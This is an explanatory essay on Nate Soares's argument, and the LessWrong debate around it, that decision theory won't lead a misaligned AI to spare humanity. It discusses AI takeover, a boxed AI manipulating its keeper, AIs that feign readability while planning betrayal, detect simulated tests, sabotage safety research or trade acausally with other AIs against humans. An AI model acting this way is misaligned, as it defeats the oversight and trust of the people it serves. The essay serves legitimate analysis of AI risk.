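# Nate Soares on why decision theory won't make a misaligned AI spare humanity

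## Why does Soares say that a cooperative decision theory gives humans nothing by default?

Nate Soares published the essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* in October 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay is about a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are not those its makers wanted, that is powerful enough to take over the world. Soares and many others expect such an AI to kill everyone, because humans take up matter and energy that it could use for something else. Some people take comfort in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. They suppose that a clever enough AI would follow a theory under which agents can cooperate without communicating, and so would leave humanity a share of the universe.

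Soares was responding to a tweet by Will Eden, who had suggested that a paperclipper might leave humans some stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. A paperclipper is the standard example of a misaligned AI, one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Soares grants that it would cooperate with some agents, but only when cooperation would lead to more paperclips. He argues that humans who simply build a paperclipper and let it go give it no such reason to cooperate. He doesn't rule out a trade between humans and a paperclipper, but says it won't happen by default.

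### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

These theories lead to different choices when somebody has predicted what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the standard case, a predictor sets out two boxes. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only box A, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The player chooses after the predictor has filled box A or left it empty.

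Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should consider only what its action causes. The player can no longer change what is in the boxes, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than box A alone, so a CDT agent takes both. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent also considers whatever depends on the output of its decision procedure, including other people's predictions of it. LDT includes functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, and updateless decision theory (UDT). An LDT agent takes only box A and usually gets the million if the predictor is reasonably accurate.

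Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed UDT, explained how the contents of a box can depend on a later choice in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treated the agent as a program S that receives an input X and returns an output. Any other program that calls S with the same input will get the same output, and so will one that calls a different program S′ which always agrees with S. A predictor who runs an accurate model of the agent is running something like S′, so the output of S also determines what the model returned, though no signal travels back in time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has likened this to the power to write on whiteboards light-years away. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares tells Carlsmith that much of the apparent magic comes from a faulty framing.

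The predictor need not be especially good. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, and the player values every dollar equally. Box A alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average. Both boxes are worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since a player who takes both finds the million only when the predictor has erred. Taking one box is better when

*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to 2*p* > 1.001, or *p* > 0.5005. This is the threshold of 50.05% that Soares cites. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. But the player does need that sliver of accuracy. At exactly 50% the prediction has no connection with the choice, and taking both boxes is simply worth $1,000 more.

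The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure. Suppose two players each have one paperclip, which they can keep (defect) or give to the other player (cooperate), and any paperclip given away becomes two. If both cooperate, each ends with two paperclips, and if both defect, each ends with one. If only one defects, the defector ends with three and the cooperator with none. The players choose separately and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. A CDT agent defects because keeping its paperclip leaves it one paperclip better off whatever the other player does. Two LDT agents that understand each other's reasoning can do better, since each sees that the other will cooperate only if it does too. In acausal trade, parties who cannot communicate make this kind of exchange, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do.

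### Omicron and the cooperate-rock

Results like these have given LDT agents a reputation for being friendly, which Soares disputes. In his opening parable, Omicron, the little sister of the predictor Omega, puts $1,000,000 in box A and $1,000 in box B, and tells an LDT agent that she had already decided whether to fill box A. The LDT agent takes both boxes. This astonishes a CDT agent who is watching and thought LDT agents always take only one. But Omicron's decision did not depend on what the LDT agent would do, so the agent had nothing to gain by taking only one box.

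A rock with the word "cooperate" on it plays the same part in the prisoner's dilemma. Soares uses "cooperate-rock" for any player who cooperates whatever the other side does. An LDT agent defects against such a player, and in the paperclip game it gets three paperclips instead of two by doing so.

Soares describes an exception, in which an agent expects 10% of its opponents to be cooperate-rocks. The other 90% cooperate only with a player who cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a cooperate-rock. He gives no payoffs, but under those of the paperclip game, an agent that cooperates with everybody gets two paperclips every time. An agent that exploits the rocks gets three in a tenth of its games. In the rest, its opponents defect, so it does best to defect too and get one. Its average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The agent therefore cooperates with rocks because doing so gets it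 more paperclips. With these payoffs, cooperating with everybody is better as long as the agent expects rocks to make up less than half of its opponents.

So whether an LDT agent spares a cooperate-rock depends on which other agents exist. Soares thinks that the real population of agents, weighted by how many paperclips they can offer, contains too few who would punish the exploitation of rocks. He writes, "The way to avoid being defected against is to stop being cooperate-rock." He calls his claim about the population a fairly strong guess. It is the least secure step in the argument and can hardly be more than a guess, since nobody has observed any of the agents concerned.

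Soares argues that humans who launch a paperclipper are likely to be cooperate-rocks themselves. The AI could reward them only after its release, when they have already done their part. Doing so makes sense for the AI only if the humans would have held it back had it been going to betray them, which is what Soares means by dependence. He expects that humanity will launch the AI because it cannot stop itself, in which case it would have launched an AI that would betray it just as readily. The launch then doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, just as the contents of Omicron's boxes don't depend on what the LDT agent chooses, so the AI turns the humans into paperclips.

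A little algebra shows how much dependence a bargain requires. Let *a* be the probability that humans release an AI which would later hand them a share *f* of the universe, and *b* the probability that they release one which would keep everything. If the AI gets nothing without release and values every paperclip equally, handing over the share pays only when

*a* × (1 − *f*) > *b*.

If *a* equals *b*, even the smallest share is too much for the AI to give. To earn half the universe, humans would have to be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI as the traitor. To earn a millionth, they would have to be only about one part in a million more likely to release the honest AI. So the argument is much stronger against a large gift than against a tiny one, and the few stars or galaxies Eden had hoped for would be tiny. To rule out a gift of that size, Soares has to show that what the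 AI will do has almost no effect on whether humans release it, not merely that humans are poor judges of what it will do.

This core argument doesn't cover two possibilities. Humans might keep the AI in a box until they understood it well enough to make its release conditional. Training might also make an AI value kindness for its own sake, though Soares disputes this in a companion essay, *Niceness is unnatural*.

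### Wei Dai on Yudkowsky's early position

In the comments on the essay, Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the confusion that Soares wanted to clear up. About fifteen years earlier, the two had argued about a game between smart and dumb players in which only the smart ones could work out which rounds were private. Dai thought that smart players would defect in private rounds. Yudkowsky replied that the dumb players would foresee this, and that the smart players, knowing this, would choose to cooperate. Dai took the reply to imply that humans could cooperate with a superintelligence in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. On that reading, if nobody could solve alignment, humanity would cooperate by building the AI anyway, and the AI would reciprocate by treating people well.

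Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to each other, rather than good at coordinating with each other "and not so with us". He said that by a dumb player he had meant one that could not compute the game's pseudorandom numbers but could still simulate the other players accurately. He had not realised that the conversation was about humans, and he apologised. Dai then pointed to another comment from the old thread, in which Yudkowsky plainly discusses Dai's own rough mental model of a smart player.

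That comment supports Dai on the history, but it also contains the condition Soares relies on. Yudkowsky warned there that a person who models these agents wrongly will suffer for it, because the agents will calculate that the person's action does not depend on what the agents compute. His early position was that an LDT agent would cooperate with those who could predict it, and he left open whether humans can.

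Another commenter replied to Dai that the AI would have a duty to cooperate only if humanity's choice to build it depended on its cooperation, which at present it seems not to. The commenter concluded that building a superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. Dai objected, correctly, that the classic dilemma rules out seeing the other player's move, and that Yudkowsky added the idea of conditioning on that move through simulation or logical inference. The correction does not help humans, because LDT agents cooperate only when such conditioning is possible. Dai also thought the early Yudkowsky was too optimistic about people's ability to make such predictions, and ended by calling the dispute a historical footnote.

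### Not knowing which agent one is

A commenter who broadly agreed with Soares raised a different hope. It starts from the feature that gives updateless decision theory (UDT) its name, which Dai illustrates with counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

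The commenter wondered whether a complete version of the theory would have an agent reason from an even earlier point, before it knew which agent it was. An agent that might turn out to be a human or a paperclipper could well favour a rule that whoever wins spares the loser. The commenter admitted that the idea might be crazy, and later called it the most plausible path from UDT to a good outcome, but not a likely one.

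The agent in counterfactual mugging knows throughout that it wants money, and its policy earns it money on average, whereas a paperclipper that set aside its knowledge of its own values would be giving up paperclips for agents it might have been. Another commenter saw no incentive for an agent to do this once it knows what it values, and added that its guesses from behind the veil might not match the values that exist in the multiverse. A third pointed out that an AI doesn't need such a compassionate theory to take over the world, and that afterwards it may have no rivals to push it towards one. Humans would then have to build the theory in beforehand, which is again an alignment problem.

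### Cooperation between near-copies

The commenter who objected to the veil also thought it was an odd thing to focus on, since other kinds of acausal cooperation, such as evidential cooperation in large worlds, assume much less. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others are cooperating too, even if they can't influence each other. This only requires a decision theory under which an agent cooperates with its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidential decision theory, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about the world, meets this requirement, as do some variants of CDT.

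This widens the question beyond LDT, but it does little for the people who launched the AI. In the paperclip game, a player who cooperates gives up one paperclip and gains two multiplied by *C*, where *C* is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the first one does. Cooperating is worthwhile when *C* is above one half. *C* is 1 between exact copies, but close to zero between a superintelligence and people who would have launched it regardless. One commenter on the essay suspected that how much correlation an agent sees is a free parameter, like its starting beliefs, so that one design might recognise only near-perfect copies of itself and another anything that reasons remotely as it does. Even so, the commenter expected the resulting human influence on the AI to have random effects and not to help humans get good treatment. The AI's partners would be minds like its own elsewhere,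 and they would help humans only if some of them wanted humans spared and offered something in return.

### Doubts about the theory itself

FDT is disputed. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent following the theory must suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function returns a different output from the one it actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out what would follow from this, and they flag it as the main open question for the theory. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a given choice, which is an ordinary possibility. Soares acknowledges the gap in a footnote, where he reserves the name LDT for the correct and complete theory, whatever it turns out to be. Until someone supplies that theory,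 nobody can calculate exactly how far a human decision depends on an AI's later conduct. This makes a half-informed human overseer a harder case than the cooperate-rock, which is easy on any version of the theory.

It is also uncertain whether a powerful AI would follow a theory of this kind. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that acausal theories maximise expected utility as they calculate it, which does not imply that agents who follow them will acquire more resources than others. But a paperclipper that followed CDT would be no more generous. Once it had taken over, sparing its makers could not cause them to have released it, so it would keep the paperclips.

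## Could humans bargain with the AI, fool it or threaten it?

Soares's pessimism about what happens by default doesn't settle what people could do while they still control the AI. Much of *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* is a dialogue with an imagined objector who suggests ways to make the AI share, including honest bargains, tricks and threats.

### The paperclipper in the box

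The objector imagines holding the key to a box with a paperclipper inside. The AI gets nothing if it stays there, so the objector offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares first replies that the AI "hacks through you like butter", by manipulating its keeper or breaking out some other way. He adds that in practice a bureaucracy would hold the key, and would release the AI because competitors were close behind. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AI cannot manipulate its keeper and that the keeper alone decides.

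This keeper does have paperclips to offer. But the AI will keep its promise of half the universe only if its release depended on whether it would, and it will consider that question in the distant future, when it is far more intelligent. Suppose the keeper looks at the code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance the AI will keep its promise. That is worth a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than anything the next AI would offer, so the keeper opens the box. The keeper would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the release didn't depend on whether the AI would keep its promise, and the AI gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it.

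To earn half the universe, a keeper who approved 90% of honest AIs would have to reject more than 55% of the traitors. Even that would be hard, because the traitors are superintelligent and want to pass.

An AI that intended to keep its word would want the human it bargains with to be able to see this. But an AI has an even stronger incentive to seem readable while planning to keep everything for itself. Soares imagines a paperclipper that leaves a few obscure parts in a mind a human can otherwise follow. The human decides it is probably trustworthy. An alien superintelligence reads the same parts and sees that the AI cooperates only with those who can read its password, which is "potato". The AI then cooperates with the alien and betrays the human.

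Understanding most of the AI isn't enough, because the part humans can't follow may determine whether the AI keeps its side of the bargain. Soares argues that if the AI is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can interpret, it can offer no evidence of its honesty that a treacherous AI couldn't also offer.

### Competition from the next AI

Even humans who could read a boxed AI perfectly might fail to make a deal with it. If rival teams are building similar AIs and are not far behind, the next AI can offer the boxed one better terms than the humans do. One reader worked through an example in a comment, most of which they wrote before looking at Soares's own list of obstacles.

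In the example, AI A wants paperclips and is in the box. AI B, which another lab will soon release without precautions, wants staples. The keeper refuses to release A unless it makes itself readable and gives half the universe to human values. A and B can do better through acausal trade. A turns the keeper down, which allows B to exist, and B fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. A gets three quarters instead of half, B gets a quarter instead of almost nothing, and the humans get nothing.

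The humans can't solve the problem by asking for less if both AIs could reach the same resources. When the humans demand a share *h*, A is left with 1 − *h*, so B can offer A slightly more than 1 − *h* and still keep nearly *h*. The humans can't match the offer because they don't control what B does. The trade requires A to predict B before B exists, and B must have a reason to give A its share afterwards. Soares says only that the two AIs may well manage this.

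The commenter then supposed that humanity was perfectly coordinated and only ever ran one boxed AI. That AI might still make a deal with expanding alien civilisations, turning down the humans and leaving this region undefended for the aliens to take. But the aliens would arrive later than the AI could have, and they can't compensate for the years they would miss. The humans can therefore bargain for what the AI would do with the region until the aliens get there.

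The same point gives humans a little leverage over B. If B starts six months after A, it reaches every star six months later. If, to simplify, each AI settles a sphere with a radius of ten billion light-years, an extra half light-year of radius adds only about one part in seven billion to the volume, but that contains trillions of stars. The commenter thought that humans could plausibly get "a solid galaxy or ten", and saw no further obstacle to such small bargains if the box is perfect, the keeper can't be manipulated and the AI can make itself fully readable. Soares also accepts that there is a chance of a trade under those conditions. The disagreement with the objector is mostly about whether anybody could meet them.

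### Saying what humans want

The keeper also has to specify what the AI should do with humanity's half. In Soares's example, humans want only diamonds. Even then, a phrase such as "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves a lot for an alien mind to guess, and its guess could be worth almost nothing to the humans. Specifying what is good is much harder than specifying diamonds.

Training the AI on examples that people have labelled good or bad may not help, because people will wrongly label some bad things that look good. Soares expects the AI to notice this and conclude that the examples define what people would label good. One commenter found this confusing, since a superintelligence would know what humans had intended, probably better than they do. Yudkowsky replied that the question was what humans had actually trained the AI to pursue, not what they had meant it to pursue.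 His reply seems right on this point, because an AI can understand an intention perfectly without being committed to carrying it out.

According to the paperclips-and-staples comment, this isn't a separate obstacle. A keeper with a secure box and a readable AI could tell the AI that it would stay in the box until it had translated the request into its own terms and explained the translation. The AI would have good reason to comply. But the keeper would still need to be able to check the explanation, so the difficulty is still understanding the AI.

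### Building an aligned AI instead

Soares concludes that people who could safely bargain with a misaligned AI could build an aligned one instead. To trust the bargain, they would have to verify that the AI will do certain beneficial things in return for its release. Soares argues that it would be simpler to verify that an AI will do those things unconditionally.

Soares says somebody with this skill could keep the paperclipper suspended until it wrote the code for a second AI, one that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. They would inspect the second AI to confirm this before running it, so they wouldn't have to rely on what the paperclipper did later. If the paperclipper refused, they could store it and try a different one.

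The commenter doubted that humans could get an AI to accept such a small share. Suppose a lab might produce any of many AIs with different goals, and a given AI has probability *p* of being the one produced. If they would all accept 0.1%, that AI can expect 0.001 × *p* of the universe for its goal. If they would instead all refuse anything below half, and whichever one gets out divides that half among all their goals in proportion to their probabilities, it can expect 0.5 × *p*. This works only if the humans eventually give in, as a lab with rivals close behind might have to. Another reader thought that humans might play the AIs off against each other, but likewise thought that superintelligences could probably all work out the same minimum share to demand.

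This objection affects how much they would have to offer, but not Soares's point that humans could inspect the second AI. He is less sure that anyone who understood a paperclipper well enough to trade with it could also build an aligned AI, though he would bet that such an understanding of minds would solve most of the alignment problem.

### Asking for one star

The humans could ask for much less than half. A single star is about 2⁻⁷⁵ (roughly one part in 38 billion trillion) of the reachable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle. Giving the humans one star would therefore be worthwhile for the AI even if their choice depended only very slightly on its later behaviour.

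The AI should give the humans the star only if it sees more than a 2⁻⁷⁵ chance that they would have refused to release it if it were going to keep everything. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become sure enough of their choice to refuse to give up the star. He compares the confidence it needs to about 75 independent coin tosses. Starting from even odds, it would need about 75 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the humans would have released it regardless as if they would have refused.

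A superintelligence might well find that much evidence in the records of its own release. Still, this would require extraordinary certainty about why people acted as they did, so the argument is much less secure for a star than for half the universe. But uncertainty alone doesn't give the AI a reason to leave humans the star. It would have to weigh the chance that promising a star made its release more likely against the chance that the promise made it less likely, perhaps because humans distrusted an AI that seemed too eager to please. It is hard to see how anybody today could estimate the difference between those chances to one part in 2⁷⁵.

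### Simulations, rewards and threats

Instead of bargaining, the AI's makers might try to fool it. They could train it in a series of simulated worlds, so that it would behave well in the real world in case that was another test. Soares expects that the AI would not be fooled.

The long comment described several ways the AI could detect a simulation. The AI knows roughly how much computation its own thinking requires, and it can set a task that requires more. For instance, it could build a planet-sized computer inside its world and use it to factor an enormous number. The AI can easily check the answer by multiplication, but whoever runs the simulation can supply the right answer only by finding the factors. A convincing simulation therefore needs more computing power than the AI's thinking requires.

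The commenter also argued that if the makers could simulate realistic people, they could give those people thousands of subjective years to solve alignment, and that if they couldn't, the AI would notice. Another reader replied that realistic simulated people might fail at alignment for the same reasons as real ones. That weakens the argument about simulated people, but the simulation would still take as many resources to run. These objections are weaker against simulations run by a successful civilisation, which would have far greater resources than the AI's original makers.

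The objector also suggests that if the AI hands over half the universe, humans will use some of it to run copies of the AI and reward them for having cooperated. Soares replies that the AI gets one universe's worth of paperclips if it betrays the humans and perhaps 0.51 if it cooperates, counting the half it keeps and the hundredth of the universe that the humans give back. Running more copies doesn't help, because all the rewards come out of the humans' half. To match what the AI gets from betrayal, the humans would have to return that entire half.

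Humans might instead promise to punish copies of the AI that betray them. Soares classes this as a threat, and LDT agents generally ignore threats because giving in encourages others to make more. Nobody gains anything by threatening an agent that they can predict will ignore the threat.

There is an exception similar to the one for cooperate-rocks. An LDT agent might give in to somebody stupid enough to carry out a threat that won't work, if nobody else would exploit this. Soares thinks others would. They could damage their own minds so that they, too, carried out useless threats, then hide that they had done it on purpose. If the AI gave in to one fool, it would therefore lose a great deal to these imitators.

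One commenter pointed out that the AI is implicitly threatening humans too, and that a threat is hard to define. The definition matters because refusing to open the box also leaves the AI worse off than it would like. The natural distinction is that humans have good reason to keep a dangerous AI locked up even if this doesn't change its behaviour, whereas they would punish its copies only to influence it. Soares's dismissal of threats depends on some such distinction. He strongly advises against any plan that relies on threatening a superintelligence or hiding the truth from it.

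### Bargaining while humans still have power

In the boxed bargain, humans give up their power first, and the AI is supposed to keep its side later, when nobody can force it to. Economists usually study bargains in which both sides still have something to lose. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models a misaligned AI that wants zinc owned by humans and can either buy it or steal it. The AI does best if it steals without being punished, second best if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. The punishment might be a fine or a limit on its electricity and computing power. Humans will impose it if punishing the AI would hurt them less than losing the zinc. In that case the AI foresees the punishment and trades. This requires no acausal reasoning, so a CDT agent would also trade.

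Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If humans can move to the territory of a rival AI, the first one may take less in order to keep them. If they have nowhere to go, it may tax them so that they keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets in the first period by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets from taxation in every period. If it values a gain in the next period at *δ* times the same gain now, taxation is at least as good when

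*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, with *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI taxes humans if *δ* is at least one half. In a final version, the AI has only one chance to steal, so humans produce just enough to live on and the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient.

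The first version drops Soares's assumption that humans can't punish the AI. The others drop his assumption that humans are worth more to it as raw material than as workers. The model assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, which is doubtful for a superintelligence. If machines could use the land and energy that humans need to produce more zinc than humans do, *s* would be greater than *T*, and the AI would gain more by theft however patient it was. Thompson replies that the AI may have better uses for its own computing power and so leave simple work to humans. But the AI could build simpler machines for that work, and human workers need food and space.

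Other proposals concern AIs that cannot yet take over. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which such AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. In return, humans promise to pay later if they can verify that the AIs complied and would spend the money acceptably.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, also from 2025, goes into more detail. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment and acts strategically to further its own goals. A company might ask one to reveal how it is misaligned, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had cooperated.

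An early schemer might accept a deal because it has few alternatives. Redwood Research calls AIs "early" if they have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. An AI with a 1% chance of getting everything would prefer a guaranteed 2% if it valued all resources equally. If it thought humans were only 50% likely to keep their side of the deal, they would have to offer more than 2% to make it worthwhile.

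The AI could also help a more powerful successor take over in the hope of a reward, much as A does with B. Redwood Research thinks that humans have a large advantage over this successor, because they already exist and can negotiate openly. The two AIs would have to coordinate in secret or through acausal trade. Soares expects the next AI to underbid the humans, but he has in mind a superintelligence that can predict its successor, which an early schemer probably can't do.

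These deals also don't require humans to know what the AI will do once it is all-powerful. They can check some of what they buy, such as a report of a security flaw, before they pay for it. But the AI needs to believe that they will pay, which is difficult when its developers control so much of what it sees and learns, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is an attempt to let AIs trust a company's honest offers. Those offers would be harder to believe if the company also tried to fool its AIs about whether they were in a simulation.

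*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term. An AI's promise not to take over is much harder to verify than evidence of misalignment. A company is also limited in what it can offer, because it has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future. And the opportunity for a deal might be brief. If AI improves very quickly, a company could have a model it controls too well to need a deal, and soon afterwards have one so powerful that nothing the company can credibly offer would be enough.

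## Could surviving humans elsewhere, or aliens, pay the AI to spare us?

All these deals have to happen before an AI takes over. Some people hope that if humanity does lose control, somebody else will pay the AI to spare us. That might be an alien civilisation, someone running our world as a simulation, or humans in another branch of the quantum multiverse. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them people may manage to align their AI.

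In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares answers that "someone still needs to pay" the AI in paperclips. He expects friendly aliens in other universes to find better uses for their resources. If they want flourishing civilisations, they can create them with the fewest resources in a universe that already has an aligned AI. Simulators could reward an AI for sparing humans, but they could just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully or for making corkscrews. Soares suspects that the few who care about humans have too many other priorities.

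Soares thinks people with such hopes should consider a simpler possibility, which he later called "sale to local aliens". A paperclipper that expects to meet aliens in this universe might scan human brains before it kills everyone, in case the aliens want to buy the scans. The aliens might then revive the humans and give them somewhere to live. But humanity would still have died and lost its part of the universe, and its revival would depend on the aliens' compassion, whatever decision theory the AI followed.

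### Matolcsi's proposal

The idea that simulations might restrain an AI is older than Soares's essay. Rolf Nelson suggested it in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it as "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*. In September 2024, Dávid Matolcsi published *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which sets out a version that he thought Soares had not answered.

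Suppose humanity aligns its AI, settles a large part of the universe, and then simulates many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves humans alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms the humans, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

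A misaligned AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans gains it 10 planets if it is simulated and loses it one planet if it isn't. For an AI that wants as much matter as possible, sparing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven.

The AI must bind itself before it becomes much more intelligent, and it forfeits the reward if it first tries to find out whether its world is real. After binding itself, it may conquer the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will probably conclude that its world is too large to be a simulation, but it will already have changed its own code.

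Soares had dismissed simulations run by the AI's original makers and rewards taken from whatever the AI handed over. In this scheme, a far more advanced civilisation runs the simulations and rewards the AI with resources from a world where humans won. Matolcsi also thinks its terms are simple enough for the AI to predict what would satisfy the simulators. He would give the AI the full 10 planets for leaving people alone, and two for permanently keeping some of them alive and free. No one would then need to specify everything humans value, although the AI would still have to ensure that neither it nor its successors ever broke the commitment.

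### Why this is an acausal trade

The civilisation that pays can't communicate with the AI that rules Earth in another branch. It pays simulated AIs for sparing people because a policy of doing so gives the real AI a reason to spare them too. The real AI can work out that such a policy is likely, and that its own decision will match those of the simulated AIs. Matolcsi accepts that this is acausal trade. Both sides can gain because many humans would rather save Earth than own ten more distant planets, whereas a paperclipper would rather have the ten.

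Soares objected that the number of simulations should not affect the AI's decision. He imagined that humanity survives in one branch in a billion and runs a trillion simulations there, so that simulated AIs outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. An AI that cares about paperclips throughout the multiverse would still compare how many it gets from each policy, and running more simulations gives the survivors no more matter to offer it. Soares first thought the proposal required the AI to give up the universe, but he corrected himself when Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that it required only a planet's worth of resources.

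Matolcsi agreed that accurate predictions would be enough for an ideal reasoner, but said the first AI to take over might reason more like a human and be swayed by the odds that it is in a simulation. Giving a million simulated AIs ten planets each takes no more planets than giving one AI ten million, so he would run the simulations anyway. Soares replied that relying on an AI to be irrational in a particular way is no easier than relying on it to be aligned.

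### How much the survivors would have to pay

The participants discuss the price without writing out a full formula, so what follows is a reconstruction. Let *p* be the combined weight of the branches in which humans succeed, meaning the share of probability that quantum mechanics assigns to them. Misaligned AIs rule the remaining 1 − *p*. Suppose that sparing humans costs such an AI a share *c* of its universe, and that survivors will pay a share *f* of theirs if it does. An AI that values all paperclips equally gains *p* × *f* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, so the trade is worthwhile for it only if

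*f* ≥ *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *c* is 10⁻⁸, Matolcsi's upper limit for the cost of a year's delay, then survivors must pay about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of their universe when *p* is 0.1, or roughly one part in 11 million. When *p* is 10⁻⁹, they must pay ten universes, which is impossible. They can't offer enough once *p* falls below about 10⁻⁸. Soares agreed to nearly the same condition, that if humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI when 1/(*X* × *Y*) is more than sparing humans would cost.

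An infinite multiverse doesn't remove the need to compare weights. Noosphere89 (2022) argued in *Logical Decision Theories* that such a multiverse would contain infinitely many humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, putting them on equal terms. A commenter replied that one group can have much less weight than the other even if both are infinite.

Survivors also don't need to know which AI killed their counterparts. Soares had worried that they would have to pay for obelisks and countless other things as well as paperclips. One reader calculated that if it took 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, no civilisation could afford to pay every possible AI. Matolcsi answered that survivors could choose goals at random, in proportion to how often misaligned AIs have them. If one misaligned AI in a thousand wants obelisks, a thousandth of the payments go towards obelisks. Each goal then receives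 the same share of the payments as it bears of the cost, so the formula doesn't change.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, described the trade as a possible multiplier on humanity's success, since humans can offer more if they win in more branches and nothing if they win in none. He concluded that the argument should not make anybody more optimistic about alignment or change what they work on. Matolcsi agreed that gaining more control of the future comes first, but pointed out that the trade could still affect whether people on Earth died after a failure. These claims are compatible because the trade doesn't give the survivors a larger share of the multiverse, but it does let them use a little of their share in a branch where humans lost.

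### Would the survivors pay?

A successful civilisation might prefer to keep its planets. Soares guessed that one big universe full of people is more than twice as good as two small ones, since people in the same place can enjoy one another's company. A commenter on his essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a trillion extra people would add almost nothing to the life of someone who already had a trillion neighbours.

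A small group could pay the AI without the whole civilisation agreeing. Matolcsi calculated that if people now alive divided the universe equally and *p* were one half, about 80 of them could compensate the AI for giving up 10⁻⁸ of the universe. At *p* = 0.1, it would take about 720. He said he would contribute.

Other commenters doubted that such a promise means much. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Another commenter warned against binding commitments, since acausal trade might also expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi then weakened his promise, saying he would remember how frightening the present was and would advocate the scheme unless somebody found a serious new objection. If an AI thought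 survivors were only 50% likely to pay, the offer would have to be twice as large, which would still be small if *p* was not tiny.

### Rival simulations

A victorious AI could also run simulations, filled with young AIs that benefit from ignoring human wishes, so that its younger self would think it was more likely to be in one of those. The reader who raised this argued that the AI would have a huge advantage if it was much more likely to win than humans were. To keep up, humans would have to commit resources on the order of *c*/*p*. That is essentially the amount in the formula above, so the arms race becomes ordinary bargaining over who can offer more.

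Matolcsi thought humans would usually win this contest. Running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the reward, and a human who wanted to save Earth would give up ten planets to get one, while a paperclipper would not. Soares pointed out that other AIs could also make offers. An AI that wanted staples might promise two planets of paperclips in its own branch for one planet of staples here. Such offers could be better than the survivors', but few of those bidders would want Earth in particular.

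One commenter suggested that the ancient relatives of crocodiles, or crows, could have given rise to advanced civilisations in far more branches than humans did, so an AI might try to please those civilisations. Matolcsi doubted that they would care much about their primitive cousins on Earth, whereas many human survivors would remember fearing for their own families.

### Correlated failure

Soares's main doubt about surviving branches is that there may be hardly any. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. The 20% may only reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is, and that difficulty is the same in every branch. If alignment is far too hard for people like us, almost all branches fail. Soares's example is a world that needs 75 even-odds quantum coincidences to succeed. The surviving branches would have a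 total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, and everything their people owned would barely buy one star for the branches that failed.

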